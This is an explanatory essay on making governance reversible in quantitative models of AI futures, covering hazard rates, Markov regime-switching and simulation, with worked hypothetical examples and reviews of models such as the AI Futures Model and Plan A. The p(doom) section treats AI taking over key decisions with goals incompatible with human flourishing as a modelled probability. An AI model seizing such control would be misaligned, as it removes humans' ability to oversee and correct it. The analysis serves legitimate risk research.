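# Reversible governance in quantitative models of AI futures: regime-switching, repeal rates and policy shocks

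## What does it mean for governance to be reversible in a model?

A quantitative model of AI's future is a set of equations that turns assumptions about inputs such as computing power and research staff into estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, how fast it will improve after that, and how likely a catastrophe is along the way. The modeller has to decide, openly or by default, how strictly governments and companies will constrain AI development during the years the model covers. Governance is reversible in a model if that strictness can fall as well as rise, more than once, and at dates not set in advance. The obvious reason for wanting such a model is Executive Order 14110, the US order on AI safety that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

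### What the models take in and put out

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a typical example. Its inputs are projections of how much compute (chips, and the data centres and electricity to run them) and how many researchers the leading AI company will have, along with parameters such as how quickly AI systems get better at choosing research directions. Its outputs include the arrival dates of the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and of superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. With the parameter values preferred by Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, there is a 26% chance that the two arrive less than a year apart. The group says that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

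New data can shift a model's forecast by more than a decade. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of the same kind, gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could fully automate cognitive labour, according to its web page, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. The AI Futures Project reports that newer figures on compute and algorithms bring that model's medians down to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI, a research institute, asks users to read the results of its economic model GATE as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the model's assumptions do. Those assumptions include one about governance, even if it is unstated.

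Modellers use two broad techniques. A Monte Carlo model runs many times, each time with randomly drawn values for its uncertain parameters, and reports the spread of outcomes. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, for instance, summarises 10,000 samples of parameter values for Davidson's model. A system-dynamics model consists of stocks, flows and feedbacks. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford 2019) describes stocks as the memory of a system. They fill or drain over time, and only flows can change them. At each time step, the computer calculates the flows and uses them to update the stocks.

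The economist Li Gan's model of an AI company has much the same structure. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the stocks are the company's compute, the capability of its best AI and its accumulated safety knowledge. There is a feedback because more capable AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. A model like this follows the same path every time it is run from the same numbers.

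System dynamics and Monte Carlo combine easily, as they do in the AI Futures Model, but the difference between them still matters for governance. In a single system-dynamics run, the modeller must supply either the whole path of governance in advance or a feedback that produces it. Monte Carlo allows the date of a repeal to be drawn at random, but the modeller has to include that draw. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) separates uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, from variability, which is real differences that further study will usually not remove. Not knowing how often governments repeal AI rules is uncertainty. The date of the next repeal is closer to variability, because it would stay unpredictable even to someone who knew the rate. A modeller who draws a strength of governance at the start of each run and then holds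 it fixed has dealt only with the uncertainty, and none of the runs will contain a reversal.

### The governance variable

The governance variable in a model represents how strict the constraints on AI development are. In the simplest case, it is 1 while a law is in force and 0 otherwise. It can also be a stringency index, which scores a country's rules on a finer scale, say from 0 to 100, or a cap on compute. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system that would prevent training runs above a critical compute threshold. A model of that system could use the threshold as its governance variable, with a lower threshold meaning stricter governance.

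A cap can go straight into a model's equations. Gan writes several proposed rules as limits on how a company may divide its compute. At full speed, the company uses half for capability research, the work of making AI more powerful. A pause sets that share to zero. In its example, an AI Futures Project proposal reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. In Gan's scenario, research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so cutting the share from 50% to 5% slows research to about a third of its original speed if total compute and capability stay the same. To use an index instead, the modeller has to assume, and defend, how much one more point changes research or risk.

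Whatever the variable represents, it should track the constraints that bind in practice. Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule. Without that assumption, an unenforced statute has little more effect than no statute, and governance can loosen without a legislative vote. A regime is a state of governance that persists for a time. Two regimes, strict and lax, are enough to show most of the effects of reversibility.

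### Hazard rates

Modellers can treat a repeal, like a catastrophe, as an event that may happen at any time but whose timing is unknown. They can describe such events with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate comes from survival analysis, a branch of statistics. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains it with patients followed from diagnosis, and *The mortality of companies* applies the same mathematics to firms. It also works for laws, with repeal in place of death.

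Hazards add up over time, whereas the probability of the event grows more slowly than their sum. Take Gan's example of a catastrophe hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts for a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The chance of getting through one month is about 0.99, and the chance of getting through all twelve is about 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 0.886. So the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%. It falls short of 12% because a catastrophe in March leaves none to happen in April. If the slices of time shrink from months to days to seconds, the product of all those survival chances approaches exp(−H), and the general rule follows:

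P = 1 − exp(−H)

When the hazard changes over time, H is the sum of each hazard multiplied by the time it lasts. When H is small, P is almost equal to it. P is 63% at H = 1 and never quite reaches 100%. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard rises to 1.20 a month by the end, and a month at that level would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

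### A two-regime example

Suppose governance is always either strict or lax, and the only outcome of interest is whether a catastrophe happens within ten years. The numbers below are hypothetical and chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe hazard under strict rules | 0.01 (1%) a year |
| Catastrophe hazard under lax rules | 0.05 (5%) a year |
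| Repeal rate, r (hazard rate of moving from strict to lax) | 0.25 a year |
| Enactment rate, a (hazard rate of moving from lax to strict) | 0.25 a year |
| Horizon | 10 years |

A constant repeal rate of 0.25 a year means a strict regime lasts four years on average (1 ÷ 0.25). The chance of repeal within the first year is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%. Strict rules replace a lax regime at the same rate, so the same figures apply. A run can begin in either regime, so any result has to be reported with its starting regime. The probability of catastrophe is 9.5% over ten unbroken years of strict rules and 39% over ten unbroken years of lax rules. Any mixture of the two regimes over the same period gives a probability between these values.

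### Four ways to treat governance over time

The governance variable g is 0 for fully lax rules and 1 for fully strict ones. In the example, the catastrophe hazard is then 0.05 − 0.04g a year. Between the two extremes, this formula lowers the hazard by the same amount for each equal increase in strictness, which is a further simplification.

A fixed-governance model keeps g at one value throughout a run. Ford would call g a parameter, meaning a constant factor in the model's relationships. The sample path is flat. For example, g stays at 0 and the hazard at 5% from the first year to the tenth. The modeller can try other values of g in separate runs, but policy never changes within a run.

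A steady-trend model moves g in one direction along a set path, with no random changes. Ford calls the simplest version a ramp function, an input that changes linearly over time. In the example, g might climb from 0 to 1 over the decade, so the hazard starts at 5%, falls to 3% by the end of year five and reaches 1% by the end of year ten. This model suits someone who expects regulation to mature as AI does.

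The one-way model introduces chance by making policy a step function with a random date. Strict rules can arrive at any time, and then they stay. For example, a run might start lax, switch to strict at the end of year three, and remain strict for the other seven years. With an enactment rate of 0.25 a year, about 8% of runs reach the ten-year horizon without strict rules. A similar assumption appears outside modelling. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) criticises static regulatory regimes for assuming that rules remain valid once enacted, and proposes using simulation to test AI rules before governments adopt them.

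In a reversible model, g can return to its earlier value. If the first three years are again lax and rules are enacted at the end of year three, but they are repealed at the end of year six and no new rules follow, the path has seven lax years and three strict ones. Its cumulative hazard is 7 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.38, which gives a 32% probability of catastrophe. The one-way path with the same first six years has three lax years and seven strict ones, so its cumulative hazard is 0.22 and the probability is 20%. These are only two paths, and other draws would give different numbers. Because the enactment and repeal rates in the example are equal, switches occur at a rate of 0.25 a year whichever regime is in force, or 2.5 per decade on average. Roughly one ten-year run in twelve has no switch and looks the same as a run of a fixed-governance model.

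A reversal can tighten governance as well as loosen it, as when strict new rules follow a repeal. A model that allowed repeals but no enactments would still be one-way. A modeller can also script a reversal in advance. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Governance tightens and then loosens in that scenario, but on announced dates that a developer or rival government can plan around, whereas a random repeal has no date known in advance.

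### Whether strict means safer

The example assumes that the hazard is lower under strict rules. Modelers should state this assumption, because strict rules raise risk in some models. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a rival about six months behind during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. If the rival keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk for the leader's companies, or a requirement that they do research with older AI models, lowers the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the global probability. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. The calibration is illustrative, so the result shows that strict rules can backfire but is weak evidence of how often they would.

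Delay can add risk even without a rival. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) splits the catastrophe hazard into state hazard, which builds up for every month that an AI of a given capability is in use, and step hazard, which comes with each gain in capability however fast it happens. Slower development spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless the extra months yield enough safety research to offset the increase. Gan cites a related result by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself unsafe.

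A reader persuaded by these arguments can swap the two hazards in the example, so that the hazard is 5% a year under strict rules and 1% under lax ones. The repeal and enactment rates work as before, but a repeal now lowers the probability of catastrophe.

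## How do current models of AI's future represent governance?

Well-known models of AI's future leave governance out of the equations, hold it fixed, or change it on a schedule. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) lets power pass at random to a government with different aims, but only once, and its model is about AI that governments use in their own administration. A modeller could add reversals to any of these models, but how much work that takes depends on where governance enters the model.

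### Governance outside the equations

A law would most naturally enter the AI Futures Model through its projections of the leading company's compute and research staff. A cap on compute would lower the compute projections, which would affect the arrival date of superintelligence through the model's other equations. If the projections include no such cap, the forecast is conditional on governments never slowing the company down in that way. Epoch AI's GATE forecasts are also conditional on an assumption about governance.

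The modeller would make governance reversible here by letting the projections depend on the regime in force. At each time step, the simulation would randomly determine whether the regime switches, then give the company the research compute that the current regime allows. With the hypothetical repeal rate of 0.25 a year, a strict regime has about a 2% chance of ending in any given month. Capability accumulates, so repealing a strict regime speeds up later progress and leaves earlier progress in place.

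This affects projected dates. Suppose that some advance takes three years at full speed and that strict rules cut research to a third of that speed, roughly the effect of Gan's 5% research share. If the strict rules are never lifted, the advance takes nine years. If they are in force half the time, research averages two-thirds of full speed and the advance takes four and a half years. The delay is then a year and a half, a quarter of the six-year delay under permanent rules. This arithmetic ignores growth in compute and the feedback from AI that speeds up research, both of which a full model would include.

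Assumptions about governance can matter as much as technical ones. In the scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced in July 2026, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments do not act, and in 2040 if they do. The group chose the policy in its scenario, so the gap between the dates shows how large an effect it expects, not a measured effect.

### Fixed probabilities and fixed choices

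Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. They break the path to catastrophe into four steps and give each a probability:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a set period.
- p₂ is the chance that it then takes over key decisions.
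- p₃ is the chance that an AI which has taken over has goals incompatible with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at the outset cannot correct them when circumstances change.

The total probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The first term covers AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers AI that goes wrong later. If all four probabilities are 50%, the terms are 12.5% and 6.25%, which add up to about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities and offer their own values only as illustrations.

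This formula has no symbol for governance, although laws could plausibly affect every term. A ban on development would lower p₁, a requirement for human control would lower p₂, and public money for safety research might lower p₃ and p₄. But each probability is a single number for the whole period, so if governments pass a law and later repeal it, a modeller has to average its effect over that period.

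A reversible version would replace p₁ and p₂ with hazard rates that differ between the strict and lax regimes, because arrival and takeover happen at particular times. Misalignment is a property of the AI that takes over, so p₃ should instead depend on the rules in force when developers built that AI. Ten years of careful regulation would do little to lower p₃ if a government repealed the rules just before developers trained that AI.

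Reversal also changes the planner's choice, which in the paper is between building transformative AI and never building it. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows at 1.75% a year. With one, it might grow at 30%. A planner who discounts the future at 3% a year and has moderately high risk aversion would accept at most about a 0.28% probability of immediate misalignment. (The paper's text says 0.0028%, but its table lists the probability as 0.0028.) With logarithmic utility, under which extra consumption can add value without limit, the maximum rises to 45%. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth diminishes.

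Both figures depend on the assumption that a decision not to build is permanent. If a later government can lift the ban, at repeal rate r, and the discount rate is ρ, the average share of the discounted future that lies after the first repeal is r ÷ (r + ρ). With the hypothetical r of 0.25 and a ρ of 0.03, that share is 89%. If developers build the AI soon after the repeal, the ban has mostly postponed the gamble. A second ban may not help, since Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. A planner might still want the delay, especially if safety research continues during it, but should not value it as permanent safety.

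The economist Charles Jones has a simpler model of the trade-off between growth and risk. As Growiec and Prettner describe it, Jones treats the development of transformative AI as a one-off gamble that humanity either survives or does not. In such a model, rules matter only until the gamble is taken. A modeller could make them reversible by drawing a random date at which the strict regime ends and development goes ahead.

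When risk persists over time, later changes of policy keep mattering. Growiec and Prettner describe a hazard function from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that contains an explicit policy variable:

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

Here m is the extinction hazard, C is consumption and m̃ sets the overall scale. The exponents ε and β determine how strongly the hazard responds to consumption and policy. The policy variable is 1 − x, the fraction of output that society withholds from consumption to reduce risk. The hazard grows with consumption unless x falls. Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that humanity avoids extinction in the long run only if x approaches zero fast enough. This requires something like a steady-trend model, in which precaution tightens indefinitely.

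Regular repeals would undo that result. If the repeal and enactment rates stay constant and every repeal returns x to the same positive level, society spends an unlimited amount of time under lax rules over an unlimited future. The hazard during those years does not shrink as consumption grows, so the cumulative hazard H rises without limit and the probability of catastrophe, 1 − exp(−H), approaches 100%. Long-run survival would require repeals to become rarer or milder over time. A ten-year forecast is less sensitive to this problem because it does not depend on what happens over an unlimited future.

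In their own calculations, Growiec and Prettner use two hazard functions without a policy term. The hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption in one and towards a ceiling in the other. With the second function, a planner with a 3% discount rate and moderately high risk aversion accepts a ceiling of no more than about 0.009% a year. Even the strict regime in the two-regime example has a hypothetical hazard of 1% a year, more than a hundred times that ceiling. Modellers should be careful about adding policy switches to these functions, because the model starts at the AI takeover, when human governments no longer make the decisions. Reversals of human policy therefore belong in the years before the takeover.

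### Governance on a schedule

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario rather than a set of equations, but its dates and capability levels are precise enough for a modeller to use. Its premise, as summarised in Axios' *First look* (2026), is that people cannot stop superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the scenario's writers expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips.

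The governance variable in Plan A is a ceiling on AI capability. According to an unofficial digest, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the world first halts new training runs while the governments negotiate. From the early 2030s the two countries raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. In 2035 they hold it at about the level of top human experts and use existing AI to work on alignment. In 2040 they hand final control over things such as nuclear weapons to AI systems they have come to trust, and development restarts. Governance therefore tightens and loosens twice in about a decade.

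A modeller could copy this path directly, except for the 2040 restart date. The plan allows the pause to continue until the alignment problem is solved, so the model would work better if a feedback ended the pause once the stock of safety knowledge reached some threshold, instead of the date being fixed in advance.

Neither version includes a government that abandons the deal. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, lists reversibility among its principles, but he means that AI progress should be reversible. If the deal breaks down, both sides should lose the data centres built under it, so that the world returns to roughly its position before the deal. The United States therefore puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, within the rival's reach. The scenario calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

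The plan is clearly designed for a deal that will end at some point, and it sets a timetable partly because treaties do not last. The unofficial summary quotes the plan's example of the START nuclear arms treaties, which collapsed after thirty years. Astral Codex Ten adds the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. According to the plan, the main alternative, a complete halt to AI progress, could also plausibly collapse within about a decade. A repeal rate is thus part of the argument for the plan, although the scenario itself does not include a repeal.

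A modeller who added a collapse of the deal would have to decide what the world is like afterwards. Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, takes up that question in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under the plan, companies keep building data centres during the pause. Davidson estimates from the plan's own growth rates that the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 5² = 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033, and 5⁴, or roughly 600, times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

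A return to lax rules does not bring back the old risk. The two-regime example misses this because its lax hazard is always 5% a year, whether strict rules lasted six months or ten years. A reversible model of Plan A would need a random date for the collapse, a stock of compute that survives it, and a second random draw for whether the two countries destroy each other's data centres. If they did, the speed-up would largely disappear.

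Davidson doubts that the countries would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, along with most of both countries' new factories and robots, or it could keep them and race. The threat works only if leaders remain convinced that a fast intelligence explosion is unacceptably dangerous, and leaders change. How much a collapse of the deal would worsen the outlook depends on the risk without any deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it 100 times faster would add little risk, but it could add a great deal if the default were a 10% risk and no software-driven explosion.

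The scenario also leaves open how a reversal would happen. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how to make compute visible to governments but has no decision procedures. This matters for a modeller because the repeal rate should be higher if either country can lift the ceiling alone than if both must agree.

### A single change of government

Peterson models, in three stages, what happens when one government builds AI into its administration and another inherits the system. In the first stage, legislation and long-run investment set safeguards, such as limits on access and procedures for overturning bad decisions. In the second, institutions under pressure to cut costs choose how much official work to route through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise the tests an action must pass. In the third, a successor takes office and is autocratic with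 probability δ.

An autocratic successor has two ways to abuse power. It can break the rules openly, which standardised records make harder. Or it can submit one version after another of a borderline action until something passes, which standardised tests make easier, because they respond predictably and a trick that works in one office is likely to work in the next. The probability that an autocrat succeeds by at least one route is

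F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × exp(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η × scale × standardisation

F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds. The term μ corresponds to the cumulative hazard H, but it adds up over decision points and includes any vulnerability, μ₀, that exists without the AI system. Safeguards lower η, which measures how easily insiders can exploit the system. With hypothetical values of 10% for F₀, 0.05 for μ₀, 1 for η, and 0.5 for both scale and standardisation, μ is 0.30 and F is 33%. If δ is 30%, the overall probability of democratic failure is 10%. Institutions in the model weigh this probability, multiplied by the harm of failure, against the benefits of more efficient administration.

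In Peterson's result on unwinding, a temporary crisis pushes a government to automate more than it otherwise would. When the pressure passes, a later democratic government inherits the installed system and wants to keep its audit trails. It repairs the system by reducing the standardisation that insiders can exploit, but each further reduction has a larger downside relative to the risk it removes. The government stops when the next reduction is no longer worthwhile, which can leave the system unsafe.

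For example, using the same hypothetical numbers, suppose the government wants the chance of abuse by repeated attempts to be at most 20%, which requires μ to be no more than about 0.22. With scale stuck at 0.5, standardisation has to fall from 0.5 to about 0.35. If further repair stops being worthwhile at 0.4, the chance of abuse only drops from 26% to 22%, which is still above the target. This result follows from Peterson's assumptions about costs. Peterson suggests looking for partial rollback after crises as a sign of it in real administrations.

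To make the model reversible, a modeller would let governments of both types be replaced, with each successor inheriting the AI system. Each turnover gives an autocrat another chance to take power. With δ at the hypothetical 30% and three independent successions, the probability that at least one successor is autocratic is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Independence is a strong assumption, since an autocrat who takes power may prevent the next succession.

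In Peterson's model governments use AI, whereas in the other models governance limits its development, so the result may not apply to them. But it gives a reason to question the assumption, made in the simplest two-regime models, that switching back to strict rules restores exactly the earlier protection. After a repeal, enforcement staff may disperse and companies may build data centres before the rules return. If so, the re-enacted regime may start out weaker than the original, and the modeller needs a third regime or a stock of enforcement capacity to represent it.

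### Reasons for leaving reversal out

The best reason to assume that policies are adopted and stay in place is clarity. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes its policies happen because it is meant to recommend them, and that many ambitious plans fall apart once someone works through their implementation in detail. A conditional forecast serves that purpose well because, if the deal could also collapse at random, readers would find it harder to tell whether a bad ending came from a flaw in the plan or from its abandonment.

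This justifies running the conditional case first, but it is a weak reason to stop there, particularly with Plan A, whose timetable rests on the expectation that treaties collapse. A modeller can keep the clarity by reporting separate results for a deal that holds, one that collapses in 2033 and one that collapses in 2040, and then weighting them. The weights are missing. Rodriguez and Cox report that the Plan A team gives something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. The first figure covers whether a deal is adopted, not how long it would last.

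The other obvious reason for leaving repeal out is a lack of data. Growiec and Prettner say that the probabilities in their formula have no historical precedents or even close analogies. That is true of an AI takeover but much less true of repeal, since governments have revoked many laws and left many treaties, including ones on dangerous technologies. Few of these cases closely match AI policy, and they may be poor guides to it, so any estimate of the repeal rate will have a wide range. But Growiec and Prettner handle uncertain growth rates, discount rates and risk aversion by trying a range of values for each, and the same method would work for repeal. Leaving repeal out amounts to setting its rate to zero, which the record of arms control does not support.

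Simplicity is a stronger defence for some models than for others. Peterson can prove results on paper because the model has three stages and one succession, and repeated successions would probably require simulation. In a Monte Carlo model, a random repeal date adds little computation. Choosing the repeal rate and deciding what persists after a repeal are harder.

| Model | Treatment of governance | Where governance enters | Change needed to make it reversible |
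|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Implicit in the inputs | Projections of compute and staff | Make the projections switch with the regime |
| Growiec and Prettner | Fixed | Four probabilities and a choice to build or never build | Make arrival and takeover rates depend on the regime, tie misalignment to the rules in force during development, and allow a later government to lift a ban |
| Jones | Fixed | A one-off decision to take the risk | Draw a random date for the repeal that allows development |
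| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | Steady trend, if humanity is to survive | Share of output withheld to reduce risk | Let the share fall back after a repeal |
| Plan A | Scheduled | Ceiling on AI capability | Draw a random date for collapse and carry over the compute built during the deal |
| Peterson | One random succession | Probability δ that the successor is autocratic | Allow repeated successions and carry over the inherited system |

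## How does Markov regime-switching let governance go back and forth?

A regime-switching model makes governance reversible by including one rate for enactments and another for repeals. In the simplest version, governance follows a Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of the next switch depends only on the current regime. Economists have long used such models to describe recessions.

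### Hamilton's model of recessions

*A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) models postwar US output growth as switching between two regimes, one of positive growth and one of negative growth. It finds that the switches recur and that a typical recession permanently lowers output by about 3%. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2014) reports that the regimes are persistent, and that a US economy expanding in one quarter was still expanding in the next 95% of the time. With a 5% chance of ending each quarter, an expansion lasts 20 quarters, or five years, on average.

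Hamilton (2005) argues in *Regime-Switching Models* that after a fundamental change in monetary or fiscal policy, the prudent assumption is that the policy may change back. A permanent change would have a 100% chance of lasting into the next period, and he thinks a lower probability is often more natural. A one-way model of AI governance sets this probability to 100% for strict rules. Hamilton also objects to treating a past switch as if anyone could have predicted it with certainty. A model with a scripted repeal date treats repeal this way.

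Hamilton also could not observe the regime directly, since a weak quarter can occur in an expansion. He therefore built a filter, an algorithm that infers the probability of each regime from the data. Modellers of AI governance seldom need it, because policy changes such as President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 have public dates, and a simulation draws its own regimes. The filter becomes useful when effective strictness is hidden, for example when an agency has quietly stopped enforcing a law that is still in force.

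The filter has two steps, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. An analyst is 90% sure that an agency was enforcing its rules strictly last year, and each regime has an 80.3% chance of being in place a year later. The first step carries the belief forward: 0.9 × 0.803 + 0.1 × 0.197 gives a 74% chance of strict enforcement this year. The agency then opens no cases all year, which has a probability of 20% under strict enforcement and 80% under lax enforcement. The second step applies Bayes's rule:

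(0.743 × 0.2) ÷ (0.743 × 0.2 + 0.257 × 0.8) = 42%

A second year without cases would lower the probability to 17%. The same calculation shows how well a given set of transition probabilities fits the data, so analysts can also use it to estimate those probabilities.

### The two-regime chain

In continuous time, a switch can happen at any moment, and a transition-rate matrix lists the hazard rate of each possible switch. This matrix, as Virtamo notes in *Markov processes*, determines the chain completely. With the hypothetical rates of the two-regime example, the matrix is:

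| From | To strict | To lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −r = −0.25 | r = 0.25 |
| Lax | a = 0.25 | −a = −0.25 |

The negative entries are the rates at which probability leaves each regime, so every row adds up to zero.

Let p be the probability that governance is strict. Enactments add to p at rate a whenever governance is lax, and repeals subtract from it at rate r whenever governance is strict:

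dp/dt = a(1 − p) − rp

In the long run the two flows balance, which happens when p = a ÷ (a + r). This is the long-run strict share, and it is 50% in the example. If governance starts strict, the probability that it is strict t years later is

p(t) = a ÷ (a + r) + [r ÷ (a + r)] × exp(−(a + r)t)

The factor exp(−(a + r)t) is the autocorrelation, the correlation between the regime at one time and t years later. It is 0.61 after one year and 0.08 after five, so today's regime predicts next year's policy well but policy five years from now poorly.

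Chains with the same long-run share can switch at very different speeds. If both rates were 2.5 a year, the share would still be 50%, but the average spell would last less than five months instead of four years. The starting state also affects a ten-year forecast, which is too short to reach the long-run share. In the example, a run that starts under strict rules spends an average of six of the ten years under them, compared with four for a run that starts under lax rules.

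### From rates to yearly probabilities

Many models move in steps of a year, so the modeller has to convert the rates. Starting from strict rules, the probability of being lax t years later is

[r ÷ (a + r)] × (1 − exp(−(a + r)t))

For one year this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.607), or 19.7%. But the chance of at least one repeal during the year is 22.1%. The gap of 2.4 percentage points comes from runs in which a government repeals the strict rules but new ones are in force by the end of the year. These are about one in nine of the runs with a repeal.

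A model that records the regime once a year should use 19.7%, the chance of being lax at the end of the year. Entering 22.1%, the chance of at least one repeal during the year, for both directions makes the chain behave as if the rates were 0.29, about 17% too high. The two probabilities differ much more over long periods. In ten years the chance of at least one repeal is 92%, while the chance of being lax at the end is just under 50%. A forecaster who gives a "probability of repeal" should therefore say which of these it means.

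The conversion also works backwards, from yearly probabilities to rates. If the yearly probability is P for strict to lax and E for lax to strict, then a + r = −ln(1 − P − E) and r = (a + r) × P ÷ (P + E). When P and E are both 19.7%, both rates are 0.25. The conversion fails if P and E add up to 100% or more, because no pair of constant rates can produce those probabilities.

### Simulating the switches

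In a Monte Carlo model, the easiest method is to draw the length of each spell. The lecture slides *Continuous-time Markov Chains* note that exponential waiting times can serve as an "algorithmic" definition of the chain. For two regimes, the steps are:

1. Set the clock to zero and choose the starting regime.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1. The waiting time is −ln(u) ÷ r if governance is strict and −ln(u) ÷ a if it is lax.
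3. If the wait would end after the horizon, keep the current regime to the end and stop. Otherwise, advance the clock by the waiting time, switch the regime and go back to step 2.

Here is one path, with hypothetical draws and the rates from the example:

| Regime | u | Waiting time (years) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.45 | 3.19 | Repeal at year 3.19 |
| Lax | 0.70 | 1.43 | Enactment at year 4.62 |
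| Strict | 0.60 | 2.04 | Repeal at year 6.66 |
| Lax | 0.35 | 4.20 | The wait passes year 10, so the run ends lax |

This path has 5.24 strict years and 4.76 lax ones. With the example's catastrophe hazards of 1% and 5% a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.29 and the probability of catastrophe is 25%. The program would then repeat the procedure with new draws, perhaps 10,000 times, and average the probabilities.

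A system-dynamics model already moves in small steps, so the program can test for a switch at each one. In each step of dt years, it draws a new u and ends a strict regime if u is below r·dt, or a lax regime if u is below a·dt. It then updates the stocks under the resulting regime. With monthly steps, r·dt is 0.25 ÷ 12, or about 0.0208. In a run that matched the path above, u would stay above this threshold for 38 months and fall below it in the 39th.

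The test is approximate. The exact chance of a repeal within a month is 0.0206, so the error is small with monthly steps, but with yearly steps the test would use 25% instead of the exact 22.1%. The test also allows at most one switch per step, so a repeal and re-enactment can't both happen in the same step. A modeller can check whether the steps are short enough by halving them and seeing whether the results change.

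### More regimes and changing rates

Two regimes are too few if re-enacted rules start out weaker than the originals. A third regime, "rebuilding", can represent strict rules that are back in force without full enforcement. Suppose, hypothetically, that rebuilding takes two years on average if no repeal interrupts it, and that rebuilding rules face the same repeal rate as established ones:

| From | To strict | To lax | To rebuilding |
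|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lax | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rebuilding | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Setting the flow into each regime equal to the flow out gives long-run shares of one-third strict, one-half lax and one-sixth rebuilding. Rules are in force half the time, as in the two-regime chain, but at full strength only a third of the time. To simulate a switch out of rebuilding, the program draws a waiting time using the total exit rate of 0.75, then picks strict with probability two-thirds or lax with probability one-third, in proportion to their rates.

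Each new regime makes the model harder to calibrate because it adds transition rates. A chain with two regimes has two rates, one with three has up to six, and one with four has up to twelve. Hamilton writes that most applications in economics use two or three regimes because the data often contain few transitions.

The rates can also change over time. For example, an election calendar could raise the repeal rate whenever a new government takes office. To draw a waiting time, the program then accumulates the hazard of repeal until it reaches −ln(u). Suppose the repeal rate is 0.1 a year for four years and 0.4 a year afterwards. With u = 0.45, the target is 0.80. The first four years contribute 0.4 and the fifth contributes the rest, so the repeal comes at about year five.

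Finally, the rates can depend on the state of the model. Strict rules that slow research to a third of full speed add two-thirds of a year's progress to a backlog every year, and the pressure to lift them might grow with that backlog. If the repeal rate starts at 0.25 and rises steadily to 0.5 by the end of year three, the chance of a repeal within three years is 68%, compared with 53% at a constant 0.25. These numbers are also hypothetical. Because governance and capability now affect each other, the formula for the long-run share no longer applies and the modeller has to simulate. The modeller can do this easily with the stepwise test by recalculating r before every draw.

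### Does law have a memory?

QuantEcon's *Continuous Time Markov Chains* describes Markov processes as "by definition, forgetful". With a constant repeal rate, a law that has stood for thirty years is as likely to be repealed next year as one passed last month. This seems wrong for law. Over thirty years, agencies hire staff, companies build compliance into their products and courts settle what the text means, all of which probably makes repeal harder. For other laws, the pressure for repeal may rise with age. For example, a compute threshold written for one generation of chips may cover ordinary products a few years later.

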